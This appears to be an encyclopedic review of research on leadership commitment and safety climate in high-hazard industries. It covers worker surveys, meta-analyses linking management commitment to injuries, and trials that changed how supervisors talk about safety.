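# Leadership commitment and safety outcomes in high-hazard industries

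## What is meant by leadership commitment to safety?

Leadership commitment to safety is the priority that the people who run an organisation give to preventing accidents when safety competes with output, cost and time. Psychologists, regulators and accident investigators have studied it for more than forty years, mostly in factories, refineries, offshore oil and gas, and nuclear power. Researchers survey workers on how seriously managers take safety, then compare the answers with injuries or with what inspectors see on site. After a disaster, official investigators examine the company's budgets and minutes and question its executives. Leadership commitment is now also a concern at AI laboratories, some of whose chief executives say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe.

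### High-hazard work, and two sorts of safety

An industry is high-hazard when one loss of control can kill many people at once, sometimes including people who live nearby. Refineries, chemical works, offshore rigs and nuclear plants qualify because of the flammable, toxic or radioactive material they hold. Many workers die on building sites, but usually one or two at a time, whereas a refinery can run for years without a death and then lose a whole crew in one accident. Because disasters are rare, a company learns little about its risk by counting them. Researchers often count precursor events instead, which are small failures, such as a gas leak or an unplanned reactor shutdown, that could have grown into something worse.

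Safety specialists separate personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from everyday injuries, such as falls from ladders. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires, explosions and other losses of control over a hazardous process. A typical failure is a pipe that corrodes unnoticed until it splits and releases a cloud of flammable gas. A foreman can insist on a harness, but replacing a kilometre of pipework takes somebody with a capital budget. This is one reason to expect senior executives to matter more for process safety than for personal safety.

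### From belief to outcome

An executive's view of a hazard has to pass through several people before it can protect anyone. The usual account describes a chain of five links, illustrated here with an invented refinery director.

1. Executive belief: what a company's top leaders themselves think about how likely and how serious a hazard is. The director thinks a large gas explosion could well happen in her own time at the site.
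2. Management commitment: the priority that managers give to safety in their decisions, spending and conduct. She brings forward the replacement of old pipework, keeps two inspectors whom the finance department wanted to cut, and stops tying the site manager's bonus to volume alone.
3. Perceived management commitment: workers' own rating of that priority. Operators notice that the plant shut down for the repair in a month when prices were high.
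4. Safety behaviour: what workers do, either following rules (compliance) or volunteering effort for safety (participation). An operator reports a weeping joint that he would have ignored the year before.
5. Outcomes: injuries, precursor events and, very occasionally, a disaster. A fitter replaces the joint before it fails.

Any of these links can break. The director may fear an explosion but approve nothing to prevent one, or she may have no particular view of explosions but spend heavily on safety because a regulator insists. Decisions can also change outcomes without changing what workers perceive or do, which is a problem for the survey evidence. A new relief valve, for example, protects the night shift even if no one on it knows about the valve.

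Questionnaires measure the third link, and the better studies add some observation of the fourth or fifth. Inquiries reconstruct the second from documents and testimony after the outcome is known. Hardly anyone measures the first, which is what executives believe. Executives seldom complete questionnaires about how likely they think an explosion is, and they have obvious motives for what they tell shareholders or investigators. Most claims about what an executive believed are therefore inferred from what the company spent, which assumes the connection between belief and decision that researchers would like to test.

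### Zohar's Israeli factories

The survey tradition goes back to Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, and his 1980 article *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations*. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of Indonesian construction, managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, and Zohar shifted the focus to management. He proposed that employees form a shared view of how much safe conduct counts in their workplace, which he called the safety climate, and behave accordingly. The term now means workers' shared perceptions of the safety policies, procedures and practices that their workplace actually follows.

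Zohar took a stratified sample of 20 industrial organisations. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011) adds that he chose 20 production workers at random from each, about 400 in total. They answered 40 items based on practices that earlier research had found to distinguish low-accident from high-accident factories. The items covered eight themes, including safety training, the pace of work, the safety officer's status, the effect of safe conduct on promotion, and management's attitude to safety.

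To check the workers' answers against an outside measure, Zohar compared the factories' climate scores with safety inspectors' rankings. The inspectors ranked the factories within each production category by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes, and factories with higher climate scores also ranked higher. Workers within a factory broadly agreed with one another. Their views of management's attitude to safety and of how relevant safety was to ordinary production did most to determine a factory's score.

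Zohar's study supports a fairly narrow claim. Inspectors ranked the factories on their safety programmes and practices, not their injuries, so the agreement between workers and inspectors shows that both could tell which factories took safety seriously. It does not show whether the factories with the better climate had fewer injuries, or whether their managers' conduct was the reason. Zohar's eight themes also did not hold up well. When Brown and Holmes gave the questionnaire to American workers in 1986, the answers fell into three groups, and Dedobbeleer and Béland found only two among construction workers in Maryland, as the ILO Encyclopaedia recounts. Some version of "management cares and acts" appeared each time.

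### What the questionnaires ask, and how researchers score them

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, gave a later questionnaire to 3,952 production workers at 36 metal, food, plastics and chemical plants. It had 27 items on top management and another 27 on the worker's direct supervisor. Many items overlapped, so the authors kept sixteen of each for scoring and printed those. Three of them give the flavour:

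- Top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule."
- Top management "quickly corrects any safety hazard (even if it's costly)."
- My direct supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule."

Workers rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The wording deliberately sets safety against time or money, because nearly every company says safety comes first, and workers find out whether it does when a deadline slips. In Zohar and Luria's account, a supervisor who repeatedly dismisses safety problems under production pressure teaches the group that speed is what gets rewarded.

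A worker's score is the average, between 1 and 5, of their answers to the sixteen retained items about top management. A plant's climate score is the mean of its workers' scores. A work group's score is calculated the same way from its members' answers about their supervisor. In this sample, the mean score was 3.69 for plants and 3.37 for work groups.

Workers can give the same average rating whether they agree or disagree, so researchers check agreement before they use the average. Suppose five workers answer one item 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4 and the variance of their answers is 0.5. If they had answered at random, the expected variance on a five-point scale would be (5² − 1)/12 = 2. The usual index of agreement, r_wg, is one minus the ratio of the two variances: 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.70. Zohar and Luria used the version of the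 index for a whole questionnaire and found a median of 0.84 for plants and 0.80 for work groups, with a low of 0.56 among plants. They also warn that the index can overstate agreement, because people tend to use only part of the scale, which makes their answers more alike than random ones.

Plants can also be compared only if their ratings differ. About 22% of the variation in workers' ratings of top management lay between plants, and about 17% of the variation in ratings of supervisors lay between groups. The rest is disagreement among people in the same plant or group, plus noise. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that averaging individual answers can bias the estimates, and that there is no basis for assuming individual errors cancel out when enough answers are averaged.

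Zohar and Luria asked workers about managers' declarations, such as holding awareness events and giving out information, and about their actions, such as fixing hazards and supplying equipment. They expected workers to distinguish the two, but scores on the different kinds of item correlated above 0.80, and they ended up treating them as one overall rating of commitment. Workers may therefore give a manager who talks well about safety some credit for action too.

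The second is about rank. Zohar and Luria found that plant-level climate predicted how safely workers behaved, but only through the climate of the work group, that is, through the supervisor. They also report that when a group's climate differed markedly from its plant's, the group's was higher in 84.2% of cases, and they conclude that those supervisors were more committed than top management. This seems hard to reconcile with the averages above, in which workers rated supervisors lower. Either way, a worker's opinion of the foreman is weak evidence about the chief executive, and many surveys mainly cover people workers meet every day.

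### Climate and culture

Safety climate is easy to confuse with safety culture, the term that regulators and inquiries prefer. Safety culture means an organisation's deeper habits and assumptions about safety. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, treat climate as the surface of the culture, the part that workers can consciously describe when asked. Anthony Washburn, of the Campbell Institute at the US National Safety Council, calls climate a snapshot. It may look good while operations run smoothly and change once they fall behind, whereas the culture changes slowly.

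The nuclear industry's advisers introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident. Under their 1991 definition, which J. N. Sorensen discusses in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture* (2002), safety issues must receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The advisers said safety culture starts with senior management. Sorensen found that many people believed culture matters to safe operation, but concluded that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators of safety culture.

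Griffin and Curcuruto point out that numerous studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that really measure safety climate. The questionnaires also vary widely. Earlier reviews counted more than fifty variables in them, and managers' commitment was one of the few recurring themes. Beus (2019) argues that many of these questionnaires leave out relevant content or do not carry over to other workplaces, so two researchers who both report on safety climate may be studying different things.

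### Reading the numbers

Most survey findings are correlations, numbers from −1 to +1 that show how closely two measurements move together. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and +1 means that one measurement exactly predicts the other. In Zohar and Luria's study, a senior inspector audited each plant on 14 engineering matters such as noise, fire and toxic hazards, and his marks correlated 0.46 with the plants' climate scores. Observers also visited every work group seven times at random moments and recorded the percentage of safe behaviour, which correlated 0.38 with the group's climate score.

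Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measurements have in common, about 21% for the audits and 14% for the behaviour. Those are respectable figures for social science, but they leave most of the differences between workplaces unexplained. The audit correlation comes from only 36 plants, and the standard formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.69. Neither correlation shows which way the influence runs, since workers in a well-engineered plant have good reason to think well of its management.

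A corrected correlation is a correlation averaged over many studies and adjusted for measurement error, which makes a real relationship look weaker. To make the adjustment, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two instruments' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.30, the climate scale has a reliability of 0.70 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.80, the corrected value is 0.30/√(0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.40. This is an estimate of the correlation that perfect instruments would have found. The correction does not fix a biased sample or a confusion of cause and effect. If one study reports a corrected correlation and another reports a raw one, the difference between them may be due entirely to the correction.

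The same climate score can also be either a leading indicator, which forecasts later events, or a lagging indicator, which reflects earlier ones. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, describes climate as leading when researchers link it to later outcomes and lagging when they link it to earlier events, and sees no conflict between the two. The timing matters a good deal for inferring cause. If workers fill in the form after a bad accident, the accident may have lowered their opinion of management, and the correlation will look the same as if poor management had caused the accident.

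Measuring safety climate before the outcome helps test whether climate predicts safety, but how much it helps depends on the time between the measurements and on who reports the outcome. In *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020) surveyed 278 construction workers in northern Italy before and after a safety course. They used a six-item climate scale that Hahn and Murphy (2008) had validated on hospital and nuclear-energy samples in *A short scale for measuring safety climate*. Workers who rated the climate higher before the course reported safer behaviour afterwards, through greater risk awareness and better safety knowledge. However, only a 16-hour course separated the two questionnaires, and the same workers rated the climate and reported their own behaviour. In a refinery, the outcome of most concern may be decades away, so researchers testing whether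 climate predicts it have to use leaks and small fires instead. These are lagging indicators of the previous year's maintenance and also leading indicators of a future explosion.

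## Do workers' views of management commitment predict injuries?

Groups of workers who think their managers are committed to safety later have somewhat fewer injuries, with a corrected correlation of about −0.30. This correlation is hard to interpret because groups that have already had more injuries also think worse of their managers when surveyed. Most of the pooled evidence comes from four meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones) published between 2006 and 2011.

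### Behaviour and accidents

The earliest of the four is Clarke's 2006 review, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*. Clarke found that a better safety climate goes with safer behaviour, especially the voluntary kind, but only weakly with fewer accidents. The corrected correlation between climate and accidents was −0.33 in studies that counted accidents after the survey and −0.22 in studies that counted accidents from before it. This appears to favour the view that climate affects accidents, since climate correlated more strongly with later accidents than with earlier ones.

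Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled 90 published studies, excluding driving accidents. They separated each worker's own view of the climate from the view shared by a work group or whole organisation; Clarke had combined the two. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

| Rating | Safety behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
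| Safety climate, individual workers | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate, groups | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Management commitment, individual workers | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Management commitment, groups | 0.51 | −0.36 |

Workers' ratings of management commitment correlate more closely with safety behaviour than with accidents. This is to be expected if commitment affects accidents through behaviour, because accidents also depend a good deal on luck. A worker who skips a lockout procedure usually is not hurt, and a careful worker can still be hit by someone else's load.

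Safety climate predicts injuries better for groups than for individuals mostly because injuries are rare. If one worker in twenty is hurt in a year, a single worker's record is nearly always zero, whatever the managers are like. Totals for groups of forty differ from one group to another, giving climate some variation to predict. Averaging forty opinions also removes some individual quirks. The group figures rest on far less data, though. The −0.14 for individual climate comes from 27,639 workers, the −0.39 for group climate from 421 groups, and the −0.36 for management commitment from only three studies with 80 groups in total.

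Christian and colleagues also tested whether climate could affect accidents through behaviour. Climate correlated 0.49 with safe behaviour, which in turn correlated −0.31 with accidents among individuals. If climate affects accidents only by changing behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about the product of these figures, −0.15, and the observed correlation was −0.14. A fuller model, in which climate raises safety knowledge and motivation and these in turn change behaviour, also fitted acceptably once they had added a link from motivation to knowledge. These results are consistent with climate affecting accidents through behaviour, but they do not establish the direction of influence, and only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time.

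In *Safety at Work*, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) examined how job demands and job resources relate to burnout, engagement and safety. The most important demand differed by industry, but a supportive environment was consistently the resource that explained the most variance. A supportive environment includes more than managers' commitment to safety, so the result supports the general idea that workplace support matters but doesn't measure the role of management commitment on its own.

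### Surveys before injuries, and injuries before surveys

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is the most useful of the four for judging cause. Researchers had often surveyed workers, looked up the previous year's injuries, and reported the correlation as though climate had predicted them. Beus and colleagues argue that such studies test whether injuries change what workers think. They therefore kept only studies in which they could tell whether the injuries came before or after the survey, and analysed the two groups separately. They also looked for unpublished work, including dissertations and conference papers, which reduces the risk that disappointing results were left out.

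| What came first, and what followed | Corrected correlation | Effect sizes | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment rated, then injuries | −0.30 | 10 | 431 groups |
| Injuries, then commitment rated | −0.22 | 6 | 120 groups |
| Injuries, then commitment rated | −0.12 | 10 | 5,903 workers |
| Climate rated, then injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 groups |
| Injuries, then climate rated | −0.29 | 10 | 251 groups |
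| Injuries, then climate rated | −0.16 | 32 | 16,011 workers |

An effect size here is one correlation from one sample. The notes to the original table label the sample figures "participants", but in the group rows they must be groups or sites. One group-level row pools three studies with a total of 28, which would be implausibly few people. Zohar's 2000 study of a metal-processing plant, which Beus and colleagues include, covered 534 workers in 53 groups by Christian and colleagues' count, so that study alone would have exceeded a total of 448 workers. The headline figure of −0.30 therefore describes 431 work groups or sites, which is a decent sample for this field but a small one for a claim about industry in general.

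The table has no row for studies that measured individual workers' views first and their injuries later. Beus and colleagues found only one such study, by Hofmann and Morgeson in 1999, with 49 workers and a correlation of −0.28. Almost all the evidence on whether workers' views predict injuries is therefore about groups.

This gap probably explains Clarke's pattern. Almost all the individual-level studies counted past injuries, and individual-level correlations are weak for the reasons above. Pooling them with group-level correlations therefore lowers the backward-looking average and makes the forward-looking one appear stronger. When Beus and colleagues compared groups with groups, the order reversed for climate as a whole, with injuries predicting later climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). They describe the difference as very small, and with 10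 and 11 effect sizes it could easily be due to chance.

Management commitment is the exception to that reversal, because it predicted injuries better than injuries predicted it. No other part of the questionnaires predicted injuries more strongly, though ratings of how freely workers report safety problems did equally well, based on three studies. Commitment was also the only part whose prediction held up across workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated the range that should contain 95% of the true correlations in different settings. For climate as a whole, the range was −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate might go with no fewer injuries, or even with more. For commitment, it was −0.41 to −0.18, entirely below zero.

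Workers' ratings of managers' safety practices predicted later injuries at only −0.09 (six studies, 195 groups), compared with −0.30 for ratings of commitment. If commitment works because managers do things, ratings of what they do should predict injuries at least as well as ratings of how much they care. However, the estimate for practices is imprecise, and the observed average is compatible with anything from −0.35 to +0.19. The line between practices and commitment is also blurry. Christian and colleagues counted managers' practices, values and communication all as commitment, so their −0.36 and the −0.30 here do not measure quite the same thing. Still, ratings of commitment may reflect general goodwill towards the company as well as what managers have done.

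### How much a correlation of −0.30 is worth

Take 200 sites and divide them at the median, so that 100 have better-rated managers and 100 have worse-rated ones. If commitment and injuries were unrelated, 50 sites in each half would have above-median injuries. When both measures follow a normal distribution, the expected share among the better-rated sites is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = −0.30, the arcsine is −0.305, dividing by π gives −0.097, and the share is 0.403. So about 40 of the 100 sites with better-rated managers have above-median injuries, against about 60 of the 100 with worse-rated managers.

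By the same formula, if two sites are picked at random, the one whose managers are rated better will have fewer injuries about 60% of the time. An inspector who could visit only half the sites, and chose those where workers rated management lowest, would find 60 of the 100 high-injury sites, compared with 50 if the choice were random. That improvement is worth having if the survey is cheap, but the ratings would be a poor basis for telling any particular plant that it is safe.

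The −0.30 correlation is corrected for error in the questionnaire, but an inspector has to use the questionnaire as it is. At the uncorrected average of −0.27, about 41% of better-rated sites have above-median injuries and 59% have below-median injuries. Beus and colleagues expect the correlation to range from −0.41 to −0.18 across workplaces, which puts the share of better-rated sites with above-median injuries between about 37% and 44%. Real injury counts are also far from normally distributed because they bunch at zero, especially at small sites, so these percentages show the scale of the relationship and are not a forecast for a given industry.

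### Why prediction in both directions matters for cause

Workers' ratings of management commitment predict later injuries, but they are also correlated with earlier injuries, so at least three explanations fit the data. If the ratings were correlated only with later injuries, it would be fairly natural to conclude that something about management affects injuries.

Workers' ratings of management commitment could correlate with the previous year's injuries for three reasons. First, committed managers may prevent injuries year after year, which would explain last year's low count, this year's good rating and next year's low count. The correlation would then appear even if injuries had not changed workers' opinions. Second, an accident may lower workers' opinion of management before they fill in the form. Third, working conditions may cause both injuries and poor ratings. A sawmill with old,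 badly guarded machines injures people and also looks neglected, however sincere the current manager may be.

Measuring opinions before injuries only partly separates the effect of opinions on injuries from the effect of injuries on opinions, because injury rates tend to persist. As a rough illustration, suppose injuries in one period correlate 0.50 (an invented figure) with injuries at the same sites in the next, and workers' ratings only reflect past injuries and have no influence of their own. Ratings would still correlate with later injuries. For climate as a whole, that correlation would be −0.29 × 0.50, or about −0.15, which is more than half of the −0.24 correlation between climate and later injuries. A researcher who looked only at the −0.24 would mistake that part of it for an effect of climate.

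Past injuries seem to explain only part of the correlation between workers' ratings of management commitment and future injuries. The ratings correlate at −0.22 with past injuries and −0.30 with future ones, and injuries in successive periods correlate at 0.50. If the ratings only reflected past injuries, they would correlate with future injuries at −0.22 × 0.50, or −0.11, roughly a third of the −0.30. Explaining all of the −0.30 this way would require injuries in successive periods to correlate at 0.30/0.22, or about 1.4, which is impossible. Taken at face value, then, the pooled figures suggest that the ratings contain some information about future injuries that past injuries do not. But the −0.22 comes from six studies and 120 groups, and the uncorrected average behind it is compatible with anything from about −0.42 to zero. If the true figure is near −0.42, past injuries could account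 for most of the correlation with future ones. The calculation also doesn't rule out the possibility that existing hazards affect both ratings and injuries. Recorded injuries are a noisy measure of how dangerous a workplace is, and sawmill workers who know about an unguarded blade may rate management lower before it has hurt anyone.

The same ambiguity applies to environmental incidents. Payne found that ratings of routine housekeeping were related to these incidents in the year before the survey as well as the year after. To tell whether opinions affect injuries or injuries affect opinions, researchers need to measure both repeatedly in the same groups, or run trials that change what managers do and then count injuries.

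### Weak points in the measurements

Much of the research uses the same questionnaire to measure workers' views of management and their safety behaviour. Workers who are contented or anxious to please may rate management highly and also claim to follow every rule, which would make the two answers correlate regardless of how safely anyone behaves. In Christian and colleagues' individual-level analysis of climate and behaviour, 30 of the 31 correlations used workers' reports of their own behaviour. The correlation of 0.49 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

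The group-level link between climate and injuries does not seem to be an artefact of workers reporting both on the same questionnaire. If the shared questionnaire were inflating the correlations, they should be stronger when workers report their own accidents than when the data come from medical or official records. Christian and colleagues found that the self-report correlations were weaker, at −0.13 against −0.20 for individuals and −0.21 against −0.42 for groups. They are cautious about the group comparison, which includes only two self-report studies.

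Official records have a different fault, because they miss many injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, suggesting that workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of bonuses. Both reasons depend on management, so underreporting probably varies between workplaces. For example, two plants of equal size might each report 8 injuries, even though workers at one trust their managers and suffered 10, while workers at the other are afraid and suffered 20. If underreporting follows this pattern, the published correlations understate the link between workers' views of management commitment and injuries.

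Under-reporting can also have the opposite effect, making the link between management commitment and injuries look stronger than it is. A manager who pays a bonus for every injury-free month may seem committed to safety, but the bonus will discourage workers from reporting a sprained wrist. Ratings are then high and recorded injuries low, even though the work is no safer. Which of the two effects is larger probably varies by company, and they cannot be separated in the pooled data.

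Some items in safety climate questionnaires measure something else, which Beus and colleagues called contamination. They had four specialists review 29 questionnaires, with the authors' names removed, and mark every such item. The most common were about how dangerous the job is. Workers in dangerous jobs get hurt more, so these items will correlate with injuries even where management is excellent, and including them makes climate look like a better predictor than it is. Among groups, earlier injuries correlated −0.47 with ratings of job safety, based on three very small studies, and −0.29 with overall climate scores.

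Contaminated questionnaire items may partly explain why injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. On average, 28% of items were contaminated in the group studies that counted past injuries, compared with 4% in those that counted later injuries. Management commitment is a less contaminated measure, and it correlates more strongly with later injuries than with past ones, so the evidence for reverse causation is a little weaker than the paper's headline result suggests. Some evidence remains, because injuries still preceded lower ratings of commitment among both groups and individuals.

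The correlation between workers' views and later injuries was also weaker when studies counted injuries over a longer period. The average period was about nine and a half months, and its length accounted for 39% of the variation between results, though that percentage is uncertain because there were only 11 results. Beus and colleagues suggest that more things intervene over longer periods, such as new equipment, a merger or a change of top managers. A survey seems to be informative about the coming months and progressively less so after that, so it may be a poor guide to a hazard that might materialise in ten years. In studies of how past injuries affected workers' opinions, the effect was about the same whether researchers had counted injuries over a short period or a long one, perhaps because people remember a colleague being hurt.

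Most of the evidence on whether climate predicts later injuries also concerns minor ones. Only two of the 11 group studies were limited to injuries that need more than first aid, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to record. In those two studies, which covered 50 groups, the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.08, against −0.26 in the nine studies that also counted lesser injuries. With so few groups, the difference may be due to chance, but there is still very little direct evidence that a good climate predicts fewer *serious* injuries. The pooled studies also covered shops, hospitals, wood manufacturers and a car plant, as well as offshore installations.

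### Studies since 2019

Some later research has examined what produces a safety climate. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, pooled studies on this question and did not set out to estimate the climate's effect on injuries. They sorted the possible causes into features of the job and the organisation, relations between people, such as how well a worker gets on with the boss, and traits of the individual worker, including personality. Because of these individual traits, two people under the same manager can rate that manager differently, which is another reason to prefer group averages.

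Two recent surveys suggest that the old design is still in use. In *The mediating role of safety behavior*, Nisar, Mohd Saat and colleagues (2025) questioned 187 sanitation workers in Punjab, Pakistan, four-fifths of whom had no formal schooling. They report a standardised coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and "safety outcomes", much larger than any in the meta-analyses. However, they define these outcomes as activities and interventions to reduce injuries and hazards, and measured them with four items that workers rated on a five-point frequency scale in the same questionnaire, so nobody counted injuries. When they entered the parts of safety climate separately, management commitment had the smallest coefficient (0.17), behind the work environment (0.25) and communication and trust (0.36). They tested for bias from the shared questionnaire by checking that no single factor explained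 more than half of the variation in the answers. That test is lenient, since a bias can be substantial and still explain less than half of the variation.

In *Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Naji, Isha and colleagues (2026) bring the evidence closer to high-hazard industries with a survey of 371 employees of Malaysian oil and gas producers. Management commitment, leadership, employee involvement, the work environment and communication were all associated with better safety performance. The employees answered once, about themselves and their own workplaces, which the researchers acknowledge limits any conclusion about cause. Drawing on earlier work, they note that managers seldom admit to a lack of commitment when asked, so observing what managers do gives better evidence. They measured employees' perceptions instead because workers act on what they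 believe about management. That is a reasonable way to study workers' behaviour, but it has a weakness as a measure of managers, which Beus and colleagues identified in 2010. A recent accident can change workers' answers even if managers behave exactly as before.

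## Does changing how leaders behave reduce injuries?

In one metal-processing plant, minor injuries fell after supervisors began talking to their workers about safety more often. This is the most direct experimental evidence that leaders' behaviour affects injuries. Most later trials measured workers' opinions, behaviour or the state of the shop floor. Nearly all of them changed how supervisors, the lowest rank of management, behaved, and none seems to have changed what a chief executive does.

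Surveys do not establish whether leadership affects injuries or injuries affect how workers rate their managers, because those ratings correlate with earlier injuries as well as later ones. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by changing how some supervisors behave and comparing them with similar supervisors whose behavior they did not try to change.

### Zohar's experiment with supervisors

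The experiment is based on the idea that safe work brings little reward. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, point out that gloves and guards immediately slow workers down and make them less comfortable, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. People tend to give too much weight to immediate results and to assume that rare accidents will happen to someone else. A supervisor can counter this by responding with attention, approval or criticism the same day.

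Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried to get supervisors to talk with workers about safety more often. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers to describe their most recent exchange with their supervisor. Each week, Zohar told each supervisor how many of his reported exchanges concerned safety. Section managers, one rank up, received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority. They also learned to do the interviews themselves so they could keep giving occasional feedback after the researchers left.

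In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, safety came up in 9% of the supervisors' conversations at the start and in about 58% once the figure levelled off. These groups then had significantly fewer minor injuries. Their earplug use and safety climate scores also improved, and the changes lasted through the period after the intervention. In the 18 control groups, neither the supervisors' conversations nor the outcomes changed.

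Earplug use, which doesn't depend on anyone reporting an injury, also improved. This makes it less likely that recorded injuries fell because workers under a newly attentive supervisor stopped reporting small cuts. It is less clear which part of the treatment worked. Supervisors received a number and also heard from their own boss that it mattered, and the boss's message may have been what changed their behavior.

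### A refinery and two food plants

Zohar and Luria then repeated the approach in three companies. Workers filled in short forms about their exchanges with the supervisor over the previous two hours, and supervisors received feedback every two weeks for three months. This time senior managers also received summaries, with output figures to show that safety talk wasn't reducing production. Observers recorded unsafe acts for two months beforehand and four months afterwards.

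The first company was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. In its refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% by the end of the three months, and to about 70% during the follow-up. Observers watched for electrical work without proper grounding, tools that could strike a spark, and people leaving marked paths. The rate of these unsafe acts fell from about 20% to nearly zero. Grounding and spark-free tools prevent fires, so this is one of the few results in this literature that bears on process safety.

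Senior managers at the refinery were already keenly aware of the danger because an oil storage farm and several chemical plants stood close by. But their earlier efforts, aimed directly at workers, had produced no lasting change in how people used their tools.

At a pasta and bakery plant (248 workers, 23 supervisors), the share of exchanges that were about safety rose from 54% to 68%, and unsafe acts fell from 16% to nearly zero. At a dairy plant (187 workers, 13 supervisors), the share rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but unsafe acts levelled off at nearly 30%. The most persistent habit was jamming doors open. A forklift driver who obeyed the rule had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it, many times a day. This fits the theory quite well, because supervisors' encouragement had the least effect on the most tiresome precaution.

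These three studies are weaker than the 2002 experiment because they had no control groups. A multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently taken over the pasta plant, for example, so conduct there might have improved anyway. Zohar and Luria did not count injuries. They report correlations of −0.57 to −0.91 between supervisors' safety talk and unsafe acts, but any two series that move steadily in opposite directions over the same months will correlate strongly.

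### A randomised trial of everyday conversations

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomised trial at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. It had 364 production workers in 26 teams. A random number generator assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. One supervisor who was about to retire declined to take part, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and drew a replacement from it.

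Students telephoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how much safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to matter to their supervisor in their last conversation with him. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. A graduate student with about an hour's training showed him a three-bar graph of his workers' answers and asked him to choose a target for each bar. The researchers also telephoned the control teams but gave their supervisors no feedback until the trial ended.

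Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before the 12-week programme and again six to eight weeks after it, and 313 of them completed both. Two outside consultants, who didn't know which group each team was in, inspected every team's area at about the same times.

| Average score | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after | Gain relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
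| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Self-reported safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Inspection score (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 | +1.92 |

The climate gain is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for 60 to 90 minutes of conversation per supervisor. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because workers answered the climate questions about the same supervisor whose conversation had just changed. The inspection scores are more convincing because they came from outsiders.

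Zohar and Polachek did not measure injuries. They planned to measure again a year after the project but cancelled because the company changed owners, so the evidence that the effect lasted comes from casual conversations with participants. Supervisors also talked much less about speed, with the average rating for speed messages falling from 2.27 to 1.41 on a three-point scale. The researchers published no output figures, so it is unclear how much output the company lost, if any. The data on teamwork messages also contain an error, since the averages before feedback (0.77 and 0.84) are below the lowest answer a worker could give.

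Before the inspections began, supervisors picked out the hazards that their own teams could control, and the researchers removed any that depended on senior managers. This was sensible for a trial of supervisors, but it means the consultants' scores exclude hazards that executives' decisions would affect.

### Training leaders in health care

Mullen and Kelloway (2009), in *Safety leadership*, trained leaders in transformational leadership. This roughly means inspiring people, setting an example and attending to them as individuals, as opposed to managing by reward and correction. They randomly assigned 54 leaders from 21 long-term health-care organisations to general training in this style, a version focused on safety, or a control group.

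The trained leaders rated their own safety attitudes, confidence and intention to promote safety more highly. Among 115 of their employees, the training significantly changed ratings of the leader's safety leadership and the safety climate. Mullen and Kelloway also assessed safe behaviour, safety-related events and injuries, but report significant effects only on these two employee ratings.

The trial was probably too small to detect an effect on injuries even if there was one. Its 115 employees, if split evenly across three conditions, would make groups of about 38. If one worker in ten were hurt during the follow-up (a hypothetical rate), the control group would have about four injuries. Training that halved the risk would reduce that to about two, and a difference of two injuries could easily be due to chance.

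*WorkSafeNB S.A.F.E.R Training & Evaluation*, by Kelloway and Mullen, describes a later programme in the Canadian province of New Brunswick that covered long-term care, hotels, restaurants and municipal services. The trained leaders reported more safety leadership, but people who have just taken a course on a behaviour have an obvious reason to report doing more of it.

Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, found only a handful of earlier trials and criticised them for concentrating on how supervisors deal with employees. Their field experiment, also in health care, combined safety agents with activities at different levels of the organisation. Safety climate and safe behaviour both improved significantly, and how well the organisations carried out the programme affected its results. Because the components were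 introduced together, the experiment doesn't show what the higher-level activities added.

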